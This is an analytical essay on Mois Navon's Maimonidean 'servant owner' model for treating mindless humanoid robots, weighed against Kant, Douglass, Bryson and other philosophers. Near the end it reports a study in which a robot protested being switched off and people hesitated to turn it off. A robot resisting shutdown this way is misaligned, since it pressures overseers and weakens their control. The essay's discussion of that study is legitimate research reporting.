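# Mois Navon's "The Virtuous Servant Owner" and Jewish ethics for humanlike robots

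## How should people treat a robot that seems human but has no mind?

Social robots interact with people in humanlike ways, as carers, teachers, household helpers or companions. People readily treat them as more than appliances, so philosophers have asked whether they have moral status, meaning that others must consider them for their own sake, and whether an owner's behaviour toward a robot matters even if the robot has none. In *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, Navon (2021) argued that it does. He wrote that owners should treat a robot as a considerate master treats a servant, for the sake of their own character, while remembering that it is a machine. He took this model from the medieval Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides.

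Bar-Ilan University describes Mois Navon as a computer engineer, a moral philosopher and an Orthodox rabbi. A short biography, *Rabbi Dr. Mois Navon*, lists him as a founding engineer of Mobileye, which makes technology for self-driving cars, and as the designer of its EyeQ chips. He wrote "The Virtuous Servant Owner" as a doctoral student in Jewish philosophy at Bar-Ilan. It appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, in a collection on the moral and legal standing of robots edited by Anne Gerdes, Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Navon discusses the work of all three philosophers. Gerdes also handled his article as editor, and Gunkel was one of its two reviewers. In their editorial, *Should Robots Have Standing?*, Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022) credited Navon with a third category between person and thing, and noted that he attends more to the master than to the robot's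 legal status.

Navon limits his argument to what he calls mindless humanoids, robots that have humanlike features and behave as if they were conscious but are not. He leaves out self-driving cars and factory machines because he had not read of anyone becoming emotionally involved with one. In a note to *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, he also leaves out sentient robots. In 2021 he thought humanlike consciousness in machines was a long way off, though he took up conscious robots in later work. If a robot has no experience, nobody can hurt or insult it, so any reason for treating it well has to be something other than harm to the robot.

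### What people know and what they experience

People ordinarily decide how to treat a thing by finding out what it is. In Navon's examples, anyone may kick a rock across an open field, nobody should kick a neighbourhood cat, and a co-worker is due more consideration than the cat. A social robot complicates this because its owner knows it is a machine but feels they are dealing with somebody. Coeckelbergh calls this mismatch the gap problem. Learning more about the machine does not remove the mismatch, because humans respond almost by reflex to things that move by themselves, make eye contact and follow them around the room, and then read beliefs and wishes into the movements.

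People can feel sympathy even for a robot that doesn't look human. In February 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video of a man kicking a robot dog named Spot to show how well it recovers its balance. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, reports that the video had about 20 million views and notes that many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel.

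Most philosophers base their answer either on a robot's inner properties or on how it appears and relates to people. The camp Navon labels "insides count" holds that a being must be sentient to be wronged, and able to think about its own thoughts to be held responsible. Today's robots meet neither condition, so on this view they have the same moral status as toasters and vacuum cleaners. The opposing camp argues that nobody has direct access to another being's consciousness, so people have to go by behaviour, and robots that behave socially deserve some consideration. Some in this camp think people should go by behaviour even if they could know what was inside. Coeckelbergh, in *Towards a social-relational approach*, placed moral significance in the relation between robot and person rather than in either one alone.

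Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue in *Sympathy for Dolores* that both positions have a weak point. The test of inner properties requires properties that no existing robot has, and nobody has the tools to tell when a robot would have them. The relational approach sets a more reachable standard, but it does not explain why robots in particular should get rights. They borrow Robert Sparrow's check of whether people would put the preservation of a robot ahead of the rights of a human. People would not, which should trouble anyone who derives a robot's standing from how people relate to it.

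Navon agrees with the "insides count" camp about status but still thinks people should treat a mindless humanoid as more than a machine. He calls this a middle camp and borrows the philosopher Steve Torrance's term "quasi-moral" to describe it. In his view, the robot has no claim on anyone, but people bring a norm to a situation that would otherwise have no moral content. He finds a reason for this norm in Kant.

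### Kant's dog

In his *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant considers a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer work for him. Kant holds that the man breaks no duty to the dog, since a dog lacks judgement and so has no moral status. But the man damages his own "kindly and humane qualities", which he needs for his duties to other people. Philosophers call a duty of this kind indirect, because it concerns the dog but the man owes it to humanity or to himself. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant extends the idea to the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, and he counts gratitude to an old horse or dog among people's duties to themselves.

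Kant's view of dogs is hard to defend now. Jeremy Bentham replaced reason with the capacity to suffer as the test for moral consideration, and dogs can suffer. Navon grants this but keeps the example, because a mindless humanoid has neither judgement nor feeling. Although a robot is inanimate, like Kant's example of beautiful scenery, Navon considers it closer to the dog because people attribute mental states to robots and engage with them emotionally much as they do with animals.

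Kant's readers disagree about why the shooting matters. Some take him to mean that cruelty to dogs makes a man cruel to people. Others take him to mean that the cruelty already shows a bad character, whatever the man does next. Kant's text allows both readings, since he warns that the man may extinguish his humane qualities and adds that one can know the human heart from the treatment of animals. Navon finds both concerns in the rabbi Nachmanides, who wrote some five centuries before Kant about the biblical command to send a mother bird away before taking her eggs. Nachmanides held that the rule keeps people from acting cruelly and also teaches them compassion.

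The choice of reading matters for robots because the causal claim needs evidence. Sparrow calls it the "cruel habits" argument and points out that the long dispute over violent video games and pornography is about the same premise. Many social psychologists think it obvious that enjoying make-believe cruelty affects conduct, but many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence for this and cite national rates of violent crime. Sparrow prefers an argument that doesn't depend on settling the dispute. He imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black, who speaks politely to the white one and swears at and beats the black one. He suspects many people would call this racist and wrong without needing to know how the man treats his neighbours.

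Cappuccio and colleagues argue that abusing a robot both reveals a defect in the abuser's character and reinforces it. Navon makes much the same two claims but does not say which one his argument depends on, which leaves it open to an objection from Sparrow. Sparrow condemns cruelty to robots but sees nothing admirable in kindness to them, because no creature benefits when someone pats a robot dog every day, and because virtue depends more than vice does on understanding what one is really dealing with. If Sparrow is right, thanking a robot cannot show that its owner is virtuous, even though abusing it can show that he is vicious. Courtesy might still improve him through practice, but that causal claim about habits depends on the disputed evidence.

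### Humanlike and for sale

Cappuccio and colleagues trace the problem to how social robots are designed and sold. Manufacturers make the robots resemble people, but they also make them obedient and sell them as property. The buyer is expected to grow fond of the robot while using it merely as a means. Cappuccio and colleagues call this the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing" paradox and credit Sparrow with the observation behind it. They suspect that robot servants could corrupt an owner even more than human slaves would, because a master who knows his servant has no mind can enjoy his power without any sense of responsibility, while a human slave should make him feel at least indirectly questioned.

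They consider two remedies and find neither satisfactory. Designers could make robots less humanlike, but children, disabled patients and elderly people need to trust the robots that work with them. Owners could instead learn to care more about their robots, but they might then find it hard to dispose of them, and stronger attachment may sharpen the contradiction as long as the robot remains a possession. Navon adds other writers' concerns about the drawbacks of attachment, including that owners may avoid human company because it is "messy" and that societies may spend resources owed to humans on humanoids.

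Cappuccio and colleagues also advise against simply suppressing the sympathy. They see nothing wrong with a worker who kicks prototypes all day to test their balance, because he never had a social relationship with them. But when a child has to give up a beloved robot dog, they suggest that the parents might hold a funeral. They do not solve the paradox.

### Wales and the people behind the robot

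Jordan Wales, who teaches at Hillsdale College in Michigan, describes the same dilemma in harsher terms in *Empathy and Instrumentalization* (2020). Owners of robots that seem to be persons can accept their empathy and use the robots anyway, which is practice in slaveholding, or they can deaden their empathy, which he likens to mild sociopathy. Wales turns for help to Augustine, the North African bishop and theologian who died in 430. Augustine taught believers to "refer" their joy in another person to God, who made that person.

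Wales adapts the idea to machines. A social robot of the near future will get its manner from training data made up of the emails, messages, books and bodily movements of countless real people. Its behaviour points back to those people, though it has no self to express. An owner who feels a rush of sympathy for the robot therefore need not suppress the feeling. He can follow it with a deliberate act of empathy toward the unknown people whose lives shaped the machine. With practice the two acts may become one, so that he remembers those people gratefully whenever the robot moves him.

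Navon finds this "utterly impractical". He is religious and values the ideal, but he writes that even in religious life only the truly devout manage to channel their feelings toward an absent creator. He says Wales likens the proposal to thinking of the baker while eating a cookie, and he suggests a harder comparison, talking with a child while keeping one's mind on the child's parents. He reports that when he raised the objection with Wales at a conference in 2020, many others joined him and nobody defended Wales.

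Navon's criticism is only partly fair. Wales concedes most of the difficulty, granting that his proposal may seem "oddly contrived" and will not come easily. But he proposes a habit for a whole society to cultivate, and Navon judges it as a feat of concentration that each owner must perform in the middle of an ordinary day. The comparison with the child also fails. Looking past a child is hard partly because the child is somebody and deserves the attention, while on Navon's own premises a mindless humanoid is nobody. Navon also describes Wales as trying to make the relationship with the robot real, whereas Wales wants owners to "see simulation as simulation".

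People may not be able to acquire the habit at all. Wales cites psychological research on pairing a spontaneous feeling with a deliberate interpretation, but that research is about emotion in general, and counting dissenters at a conference does not settle the question. The same objection applies to Navon, who asks owners to keep a corrective thought in mind while they speak politely to a machine. His thought is simpler than Wales's, so it may be easier to keep in mind, but Navon does not test this either.

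### Rodogno and the robot as fiction

Raffaele Rodogno instead treats the relationship as make-believe. Sparrow had argued in *The march of the robot dogs* that people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, and he called the sentimentality involved morally deplorable. Rodogno examined that charge in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*. In a passage that Navon quotes, Rodogno compares the owner of a robot pet to a reader who is sad for Anna Karenina. The reader imagines her misfortunes without believing in them. The owner can likewise enjoy the pet's welcome without being deluded, because he only imagines that it is happy to see him and doesn't believe it.

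Navon replies that fiction is temporary, passive and confined to the reader's head, while a robot moves around in its owner's space and their relationship is ongoing. He adds that people take these relationships seriously, and cites Gerdes's warning that dealings with robots may, over time, obscure dealings with humans.

The point about time is good, since a novel ends and a companion robot may share a home for years. The point about passivity is weaker, because a hand puppet also shares a room with its audience and can answer back. Clark and Fischer, who regard social robots as representations of characters, suggest that puppets, ventriloquists' dummies and robots all produce much the same feeling of immersion. Strong emotion doesn't count against Rodogno either, because he argues that fiction moves people without fooling them. Navon himself quotes, with approval, the roboticist Tony Prescott's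 remark that people can have an authentic emotional response to a robot without believing that its inner states resemble their own, which is very close to Rodogno's position. *Social Robots* offers a related account, "fictional dualism", in which owners attribute to the machine an invented character with wants and needs. On this account, attachment to the character can enrich a life but gives nobody a reason to grant the character moral consideration.

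Wales has a better objection than either of Navon's. He notes that people choose to role-play or read novels, whereas empathy with a robot is involuntary. A reader agrees to pretend and can close the book. Someone who feels sympathy for a robot without choosing to has not agreed to pretend, so he cannot rely on the pretence to keep his beliefs accurate.

### The virtue-authenticity dilemma

Navon concludes that an acceptable answer must protect the owner's virtue, which rules out treating a humanlike robot with contempt. It must also protect the owner's appreciation of authentic relationships, in which both parties understand what they are thinking, saying and doing. Virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and forms, protects virtue but makes authenticity harder to keep. The more considerately an owner treats the robot, the easier it becomes to forget that it has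 no mind. An owner who treats it like a toaster stays clear about this but risks becoming coarse. Navon calls this dilemma the "Virtue-Authenticity Dialectic"; "virtue-authenticity dilemma" is a plainer name.

The dilemma binds only those who accept both dangers. Navon lists the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the scholars Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio among those who oppose the idea that using robots as tools will harm the way people treat each other. Followers of the relational approach may see no error in warmth toward a robot. Navon's evidence that warmth leads people astray is mostly other scholars' warnings. These are plausible, but he doesn't measure how often or how badly it happens. He still accepts both dangers, and he expects that any resolution will mean sacrificing some ideal. His own resolution must first overcome an obvious difficulty, because it makes the owner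 a master, and mastery has a long history of ruining the character of those who exercise it.

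## Can an owner stay virtuous? Douglass, Kant and Maimonides' law on slaves

Frederick Douglass saw slaveholding turn a kind woman cruel. As a boy he went from a Maryland plantation to the Baltimore house of Hugh Auld and his wife. As Douglass tells it in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass* (1845), Mrs Auld had supported herself as a weaver until she married and had never had a slave before. His cringing seemed to disturb her. She taught him the alphabet and started him on short words. Later she would rush at him in a fury and snatch a newspaper from his hands. He writes that "the tender heart became stone", and that slavery injured her as much as it injured him.

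Navon quotes this passage at length because it threatens his model, which is based on ownership. In a note he cites Harriet Jacobs, also a former slave, who said that slavery made white fathers cruel and their sons violent.

### What corrupted Mrs Auld

Navon replies that owning Douglass did not in itself harm Mrs Auld. In his view, she was harmed by accepting the belief of her time that an owner had to treat a slave as less than human and subdue him by force.

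The *Narrative* gives this reply some support. Mrs Auld already had Douglass under her control when she taught him to read, so for a while she was both a slaveholder and kind. Douglass writes that she "did not seem to perceive" that he was mere property to her. (Navon drops these words and garbles the sentence in his long quotation, but restores them when he discusses it.) She changed after her husband found out about the lessons and forbade them, telling her that it was unlawful and unsafe to teach a slave to read. Douglass writes that she then began to practise "her husband's precepts", so she did learn a rule about how to treat slaves, and she got worse as she followed it.

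But Douglass also blames the power she held over him. In chapter 6, before he mentions the husband's objection, he writes that "the fatal poison of irresponsible power was already in her hands". By "irresponsible" he means answerable to nobody. In chapter 7 he says that she at first lacked the depravity to keep him ignorant, and needed "some training in the exercise of irresponsible power" before she could treat him as a brute. She eventually became more violent in her opposition than her husband, which is hard to explain if she had only adopted his beliefs.

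Mr Auld's reason for the rule was that a slave who could read would become unmanageable and impossible to keep. Douglass thought he was right, and understood from that moment how he might get free. The rule was therefore more than a prejudice that a better-informed owner could have dropped, because anyone who wants to keep a person who wants to leave has a reason to keep him ignorant and afraid. Navon partly acknowledges this when he says that owners used force to ensure obedience, and that they would have no reason to use it on a machine programmed to obey. His reply is more convincing for machines than for human slavery, the case it is meant to explain.

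The owner's power is still unchecked. Douglass noticed that slaveholders in the city behaved better than those on plantations, because few of them wanted their neighbours to think they were cruel, and especially that they starved their slaves. But concern for reputation didn't restrain everyone. Mrs Hamilton, who lived directly across the street from Douglass, kept a whip beside her chair and drew blood almost hourly from two half-starved slaves, one of them about fourteen. The philosopher L. F. Miller, whom Navon quotes, has a similar worry about machines. He argues that people who set themselves up as masters strengthen a will that disregards everyone else, even if they have no false belief about the servant. Navon therefore needs an example of someone who holds an owner's position and still behaves well, and he looks first to Kant.

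### Kant's household servant

Kant held that nobody may keep a slave, because slavery violates the freedom that makes someone a person. He did allow a contract by which a servant freely joins a household and can freely leave it. In the passage of *The Metaphysics of Morals* that Navon quotes, servants belong to the head of the household by a right like a right to a thing, but in using them "he can never behave as if he owned them". Navon concludes that a person can be in the position of an owner without acting like one.

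In a note, though, Navon doubts that such a servant is free. Anyone who would accept the contract is probably too desperate ever to have the means to get out of it. Kant also lets the head of the household fetch back servants who have left, which seems to conflict with a right to leave at will. Navon suggests that these servants may have left without giving notice, but he asks why anyone who could leave legally would do that. He concludes that Kant's arrangement is closer to slavery than it first appears.

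This doubt weakens Navon's argument more than he acknowledges. If the servant really can leave, he is an employee, and the example shows nothing about owners. If he can't, Kant is telling someone with power like a slaveholder's not to abuse it, which is no evidence that people with that much power will comply. Mrs Auld treated Douglass well at first but did not continue to. Kant also says little about what good treatment involves from day to day, so Navon turns to Maimonides' law on slaves, written some six centuries earlier.

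### The last of the Laws of Slaves

Maimonides closed the Laws of Slaves, in his law code the Mishneh Torah, with a paragraph on the treatment of a "Canaanite" (non-Jewish) slave. The paragraph is chapter 9, law 8, which Navon's 2021 article misprints as 8:9. It first permits the owner to work such a slave *befarech*, or harshly. Maimonides had earlier defined this as work that has no set limit or that the master does not need. The owner may not impose it on a Hebrew slave. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the master must tell a Hebrew slave until what hour or up to what place to weed, and may not even order a drink that the master doesn't need.

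Maimonides then asks for more than the law requires. He writes that piety and wisdom call for a person to be merciful, pursue justice, and avoid burdening his slave heavily or distressing him. The owner should give the slave some of everything he eats and drinks. The early sages shared each of their dishes with their slaves, and fed their animals and slaves before sitting down to a meal. An owner should not disgrace a slave physically or verbally, because under scripture slaves are given over for work, not humiliation. Instead of constantly shouting at him in anger, the owner should "speak with him calmly and listen to his complaints".

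Maimonides supports these instructions with a psalm that compares slaves watching their master's hand to Israel waiting for God's favour. He also cites Job, who says he never denied his slaves justice when they quarrelled with him, because the same God formed them all in the womb. Maimonides adds that cruelty is common only among idolaters, while Abraham's descendants are merciful to all. He says that God commanded people to imitate his mercy, and that whoever is merciful will receive mercy.

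The instruction to hear complaints bears most directly on what Douglass called irresponsible power, because it lets the slave call his owner to account. But the owner also judges the complaint. Navon writes that this instruction makes the relationship more like one between a considerate employer and an employee, but an employee can resign.

### Navon's six parts

In his doctoral thesis, *The Moral Status of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Navon reads Maimonides' paragraph on slaves as a tightly built argument, which he compares to a geometrical proof. He published a version of the analysis with fewer notes, *Finding Virtue in Maimonides' Laws of Slaves* (2024), in the Orthodox journal *Tradition*. Navon takes the slave as the test case for how to treat anyone. Maimonides draws the same inference in his main philosophical work, the *Guide of the Perplexed*, writing that if people owe kindness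 to a slave, they owe it all the more to the free.

Maimonides' opening demand seems to jumble its terms, and Navon sorts them into two sets. Piety requires mercy, so the owner doesn't make the yoke heavy. Wisdom requires justice, so the owner doesn't distress the slave. Navon matches piety with virtue ethics and justice with an ethics of duty, though he means a charitable kind of justice. His example, from Maimonides, is a lender who gives a poor man back his collateral. This is more than strict justice requires and less than cancelling the loan. The whole paragraph then falls into six parts:

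| Part | What Maimonides writes | How Navon classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be merciful and just to the slave | The claim |
| 2 | Share food; master and slave both depend on favour | Piety, argued from the slave's worth |
| 3 | Do not disgrace him; hear his complaints; one God formed both | Justice, argued from the slave's worth |
| 4 | Abraham's descendants have just laws and are merciful to all | Justice, argued from the value of right conduct |
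| 5 | Imitate God, whose mercy is over all his works | Piety, argued from the value of right conduct |
| 6 | Whoever is merciful will receive mercy | The conclusion, with an appeal to self-interest |

The order is a chiasm, a pattern whose second half mirrors the first. Navon also reads it as a path to human perfection, an idea he uses in his later work on conscious robots. The change between parts three and four matters most for the servant owner model. In parts two and three, the owner should behave well because the slave is a fellow human being. In parts four and five, the reasons are that God requires it and that good conduct has value in itself, regardless of the slave's moral worth. Navon needs these reasons for robots because they might still apply to a servant with no moral status.

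James Diamond, a scholar of Jewish thought, supports part of this reading. In *The Treatment of Non-Israelite Slaves* (2016), he also sees a shift from the psalm, which concerns kindness that nobody owes, to Job, who speaks of a master's legal duties. The symmetry is more doubtful. Navon classifies "nor distress him" as justice by linking it to another commandment, the ban on pressing a debtor who cannot pay. A manuscript of Maimonides uses the same Hebrew term in that commandment's title, and Navon connects the ban in turn to the returned collateral. Part four is also awkward because it ends by praising mercy, which sounds more like piety. The historian Isadore Twersky read it as going beyond what the law requires. Navon answers that just laws can be compassionate too, but if mercy can count as justice in part four and as piety in part five, the line between the two categories is not very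 firm.

Diamond's reading of part five is a bigger problem. He points out that in the *Guide* Maimonides uses the same verse, about God's mercy over all his works, to show that God creates members of the same species as equals. If Maimonides has that in mind here, an owner imitates God by treating the slave as an equal. The slave's worth then matters in the part where Navon says it does not.

Navon also sorts the paragraph by two modern schemes. The first is the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's three stages of life. Navon calls the appeals to the slave's humanity "ethical", the appeals to God's commands "religious" and the appeal to self-interest "aesthetic". The second is the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which rises from food and safety through belonging and esteem to self-fulfilment. Navon says he uses these schemes as interpretive tools and claims no connection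 between either man and Maimonides. Kierkegaard's stages are a convenient way to sort the reasons, but Maslow's needs fit less well. Navon has to count the instruction to feed the slave first as "safety", and he uses the right to complain to stand for self-fulfilment, which he concedes a slave isn't free to pursue.

### The words Maimonides left out

The Talmud, in Shabbat 151b, teaches that whoever is merciful "to the creations" will receive mercy. One commentator takes "creations" to mean human beings and, by extension, animals. Maimonides quotes the saying without "to the creations." Navon takes this as further evidence that Maimonides cared about the merciful disposition of the person acting, regardless of who or what receives the mercy.

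This evidence is weak. It relies on the view, which Navon shares with other scholars, that Maimonides chose his words with great care. Even if he did, he may have left these words out because a paragraph about slaves doesn't need them. Diamond adds "to others" in his English translation although the Hebrew names no recipient, presumably because he thought the recipient was obvious. According to Navon, Maimonides uses the shortened saying in only one other place, his laws on gifts to the poor, where the recipients are just as obvious. Both passages are about human beings in need, so neither shows what Maimonides would have thought of mercy that nobody receives.

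Navon doesn't need the omission to make the more modest point that Maimonides cares about the owner's character. In the paragraph, Maimonides asks the owner to be merciful as well as to do merciful things. Some philosophers would not have called mercy a virtue, but Shapira (2018), in *The Virtue of Mercy According to Maimonides*, shows that Maimonides rejected their criticism of it.

### Law or exhortation?

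If an owner can ignore Maimonides' paragraph without breaking the law, much of his power over the slave is still irresponsible in Douglass's sense. Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century codifier of Jewish law, remarked that these were Maimonides' own words and that they suited him. Navon takes this to mean that Maimonides had no precedent. Diamond calls the paragraph a "codified recommendation", and Navon quotes him calling its contents "non-halakhic sentiments", which would put them outside Jewish law. Rabbi Gamliel Shmalo, in *Orthodox Approaches to Biblical Slavery*, likewise considers mercy toward a Gentile slave pious but not legally binding. The law does require dignified treatment of a Hebrew slave.

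Navon disagrees, and in 2021 he called the paragraph "a law to go beyond the law". Maimonides put it in his legal code, backed his claims with biblical verses, and appealed to the commandment to walk in God's ways. Navon argues that because God is merciful, a person who obeys that commandment has to become merciful. Navon draws on the rabbi and philosopher Walter Wurzburger, who held that Maimonides sees acts beyond the letter of the law as part of walking in God's ways, rather than commanding them one by one.

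Maimonides' instructions on slaves seem to differ in legal force. In the Talmud, the sage Samuel derives the ban on disgracing a slave from Leviticus, and Diamond himself describes it as a prohibition that the rabbis codified. The instruction about food relies on the example of the sages. Maimonides starts by permitting harsh labour and never withdraws the permission. An owner who orders a day of pointless digging may fail in a religious duty to become merciful, but the law allows it. Navon is probably right that the duty is real for a believer, but the owner answers for it to God and not to anyone the slave could turn to. Douglass describes Mrs Auld as pious when he met her, and her piety did not keep owning a slave from corrupting her, though her husband's instructions were close to the opposite of Maimonides'.

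### Why biblical law allowed slavery

Navon rejects human slavery, writing that "no ownership, no matter how virtuous, can be justified today". He thinks the Bible accepted an ancient custom and made it kinder because people at the time would not have agreed to abolish it. The restraints he lists include the death penalty for an owner who kills a slave, freedom for a slave whose owner injures him, rest on the Sabbath, and a ban on returning runaways. Shmalo adds that an owner may not take a slave out of the Land of Israel against his will. These rules limit an owner's power in a way that an appeal to his mercy cannot, because he faces consequences for breaking them.

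Under the same law, a non-Jewish slave served for life, as did his children, while a Hebrew slave went free by the Jubilee year at the latest. One rabbi in the Talmud held that freeing a non-Jewish slave breaks a commandment. In another Talmudic account, a rabbi freed his slave so that there would be enough men for communal prayer, and Maimonides accepted that precedent.

Navon's explanation is close to one that Shmalo reports from Rabbi Nahum Rabinovitch, who headed a yeshiva in Israel. In the *Guide*, Maimonides says that people cannot suddenly abandon everything they are used to. Rabinovitch drew on this passage to treat slavery, like animal sacrifice, as a concession to habit. He argued that people could eventually give up slavery because no commandment obliges anyone to own a slave. Shmalo thinks the extension to slavery was Rabinovitch's own. Diamond goes further and argues that if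 God makes human beings equal, mastery over another person is an act against God.

Maimonides did not draw that conclusion in his code. As Shmalo notes, he even ruled that a Jew who finds or seizes a Gentile child may make the child a slave. He also had no obvious occasion to argue against the theory that some people are slaves by nature. According to *The Commandment Not to Return a Runaway Slave to His Master*, he does not seem to have known Aristotle's defence of it in the *Politics*, which has no known medieval translation into Hebrew or Arabic.

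Navon is too generous to the tradition when he writes that Jewish thought "has ever sought to ameliorate" the relationship between master and slave. He cites Shmalo for this, but Shmalo's survey includes rabbis who defended slavery. Naftali Tzvi Yehudah Berlin, who led the Volozhin yeshiva in the nineteenth century, thought that the Bible commanded Jews to take slaves from neighbouring pagan nations in order to remove them from idolatry. Abraham Isaac Kook argued in 1904 that mine owners would look after coal miners better if they owned them, although he also held that a corrupt society should do without slavery. *Unshackling Our Interpretive Practices*, an essay on rabbinic slavery, describes centuries of Jewish legal codes as treating slavery as a fact rather than something to eliminate. Hezser, in *What Was Jewish about Jewish Slavery in Late Antiquity?*, also notes many similarities between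 Jewish and Roman slaveholding practices in Palestine.

Maimonides' paragraph is therefore better evidence of what one jurist asked of owners than of how owners behaved. Navon offers no evidence that owners who knew it treated their slaves more kindly, or that it kept any of them from becoming cruel, as Mrs Auld did.

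## How Navon applies the law to robots, and the objections

Navon can apply Maimonides' law to robots only if some of the reasons for it still hold when the servant has no mind. In his thesis, Navon drops the appeals to the slave's own worth, because a machine shares neither its owner's needs nor his humanity. He writes that a robot, considered in itself, warrants no better treatment than a toaster, and he calls it "fallacious, foolish" and perhaps even forbidden to treat a robot well on the ground that it is human. He keeps the appeals to God's commands and to self-interest, since neither depends on what the servant is.

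Mercy is the hardest reason to keep because, as Navon himself acknowledges, a machine cannot appreciate it. He replies that a sufficiently humanlike machine strikes people as a fellow creature, so an owner could show it genuine mercy. In 2021 he had also pointed out that the psalm Maimonides quotes extends God's mercy to "all His works", rather than to all his creatures, and asked whether this might include humanoids. The first reply creates a problem for the rest of his model because it makes the owner's mercy depend on an impression that Navon wants the owner to correct. An owner who fully corrected it would no longer see the machine as something he could show mercy to.

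Navon also gives up the original reasons for the rules he keeps. Maimonides based the rules against disgracing and shouting at a slave on the humanity that master and slave share, but Navon supports them with the reasons Maimonides gives later. That works up to a point, since anyone trying to become merciful has reason to practise speaking calmly to everybody. But the later reasons don't settle which rules should carry over to robots, and it is hard to see how anyone could disgrace something with the standing of a toaster.

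Navon also cites a rabbi who had already compared artificial beings to slaves. Yosef Engel of Krakow (1859–1919) wrote in his notes on the Talmud that people should treat a golem, a humanlike figure made from earth by means of the Jewish mystical book *Sefer Yetzirah*, as a Canaanite slave. Navon concedes in a footnote that the comparison is imperfect, because golems lacked the intelligence of today's AI, which itself lacks a slave's feelings. Engel also did not distinguish golems that merely move from those that feel or think, and Navon applies his comment only to mindless machines. Taken literally, the comment would go too far, because an owner who injured his robot might then have to set it free.

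### Courtesy and repugnance

In *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, Navon turns the law into practical rules for robot owners, meant to protect the owner's character. The owner need not feed the robot before himself, but he should say "please" and "thank you", which Navon counts as part of speaking calmly. He should not shout at the robot or hit it. Because Maimonides tells owners to listen to complaints, Navon concludes that manufacturers must program the robot to complain.

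Navon relies on disgust to protect the owner's appreciation of real relationships. An owner who is polite to a robot will start to imagine that it is somebody. But he has also learned to think of the robot as his slave, so if the relationship were real, he would be a slaveholder. Since he believes in freedom and equality, he has to give up the thought that the relationship is real. Cappuccio and colleagues wanted to remove the associations with slavery, but Navon thinks the alienation these associations cause is "redeeming".

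For a mindless robot, this reasoning leads to a true conclusion, but for a bad reason. The owner decides that the robot has no mind because he would otherwise be guilty of something terrible. A slaveholder could quiet his conscience in the same way, by deciding that his slaves were less than human, and Navon blames that belief for what happened to Mrs Auld. An owner who got used to reasoning like this would reach the same conclusion about a machine that did have a mind. Navon can answer that his model covers only mindless machines. But then the owner must already know that his robot is mindless, and the disgust can only remind him of it.

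### An owner who shouts

Suppose a household robot shrinks a wool jumper and its owner screams at it. The robot replies calmly that this is no way to speak to a servant. The owner has broken the rule about anger, and the robot's reply is the complaint he is supposed to hear. If he lowers his voice and explains how to wash wool, the model has worked. If he switches the robot off instead, Navon's view is that he has powered down a machine without killing anyone.

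Navon imagines much the same scene and says that it is "irrelevant" whether the objection would calm the owner. In his view, a slave would cower, whereas this robot objects and refuses to comply, so the owner has no slave to dominate. This conflicts with his own source, Maimonides, who allowed slaves to complain, since those who did were still slaves. The owner also keeps control, because he can switch the robot off in mid-sentence. And if the model is meant to protect the owner's character, it matters a great deal whether the objection calms him.

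Navon doesn't say whether switching the robot off in anger is itself a fault. By his standard it probably is, although switching it off at bedtime would be harmless.

Some owners may be reluctant to switch a robot off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a robot and then choose whether to switch it off. The robot was either sociable or strictly task-focused, and in half of the conditions it protested against being switched off. People were more likely to leave it on when it protested. They hesitated longest when the task-focused robot protested, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers suggest that the emotional protest clashed with people's impression of the robot.

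Navon's servant would also stick to its work and then object, but it would object to shouting, and in a rational tone, so the experiment matches only partly. Still, the result suggests that the complaints Navon requires could make it harder for owners to treat the robot as a machine.

### What Bryson meant by "slaves"

Joanna Bryson compared robots to slaves before Navon did. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that didn't function at all, and was astonished when well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) replied that people design, make and own robots and are entirely responsible for them. She used "slaves" to mean "servants you own", and explicitly not people you own. She argued that servants are useful as long as nobody dehumanises anyone, that a robot can be a servant without being a person,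 and that people may rightly own robots. She added that it would be wrong to let owners think their robots are persons.

Bryson accepts obligations regarding robots but not to them. Most of these fall on builders, who must make robots that owners owe nothing to. She thinks nobody should hesitate over whether to save a robot or a human from a burning building, so she wants builders to back up the robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body. A robot might detect and report abuse, but she sees no reason to design it to suffer. She also wants builders to avoid making robots look human where possible. Navon disagrees because he thinks a humanlike form is too useful to give up. He therefore has to deal with the sympathy people feel for humanlike robots, which Bryson would try to prevent through design.

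Bryson later stopped using the line in her talks. She had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, so calling robots slaves would plainly mark them as not human. She later realised that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history. Navon quotes a similar admission from her, yet he expects robot owners to infer from the word that robots are not human, which her audience did not do. The reaction to her provocative title is some evidence, though not from an experiment, that the word can fail to have the effect Navon wants.

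### Does the word humanise the machine?

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, suggest why it might fail. They argue that nobody can dehumanise a thing that was never human, so anyone who calls a robot a slave has already treated it as human. They compare the owner to the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were giving electric shocks to a man who was only acting. Nobody received a shock, but one volunteer checked the newspaper's death notices for fear that he had killed the man. Birhane and van Dijk argue that people who treat robots as slaves likewise make themselves slave owners in the world as they experience it, even though they do the robots no injustice.

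Navon has two replies. The first is that people instinctively humanise robots anyway, so the word "slave" adds nothing. The second is that it is good if the owner feels like a slaveholder, because the feeling will make him abandon the illusion that the robot is human. The first reply shows that the word is not the only cause of humanising, but the word could still add to it. A finding reported by Birhane and van Dijk counts against the second: some of Milgram's volunteers stayed distressed even after learning that the shocks were fake.

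Navon's owner has an advantage over these volunteers because he knows from the start that he is dealing with a machine. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier version of the Milgram experiment with a robot as the victim. Every participant gave the maximum shock of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human. People evidently distinguish robots from humans when they act. But Navon's argument depends on discomfort changing how owners think and behave, and these participants all gave the shocks despite showing compassion and discomfort.

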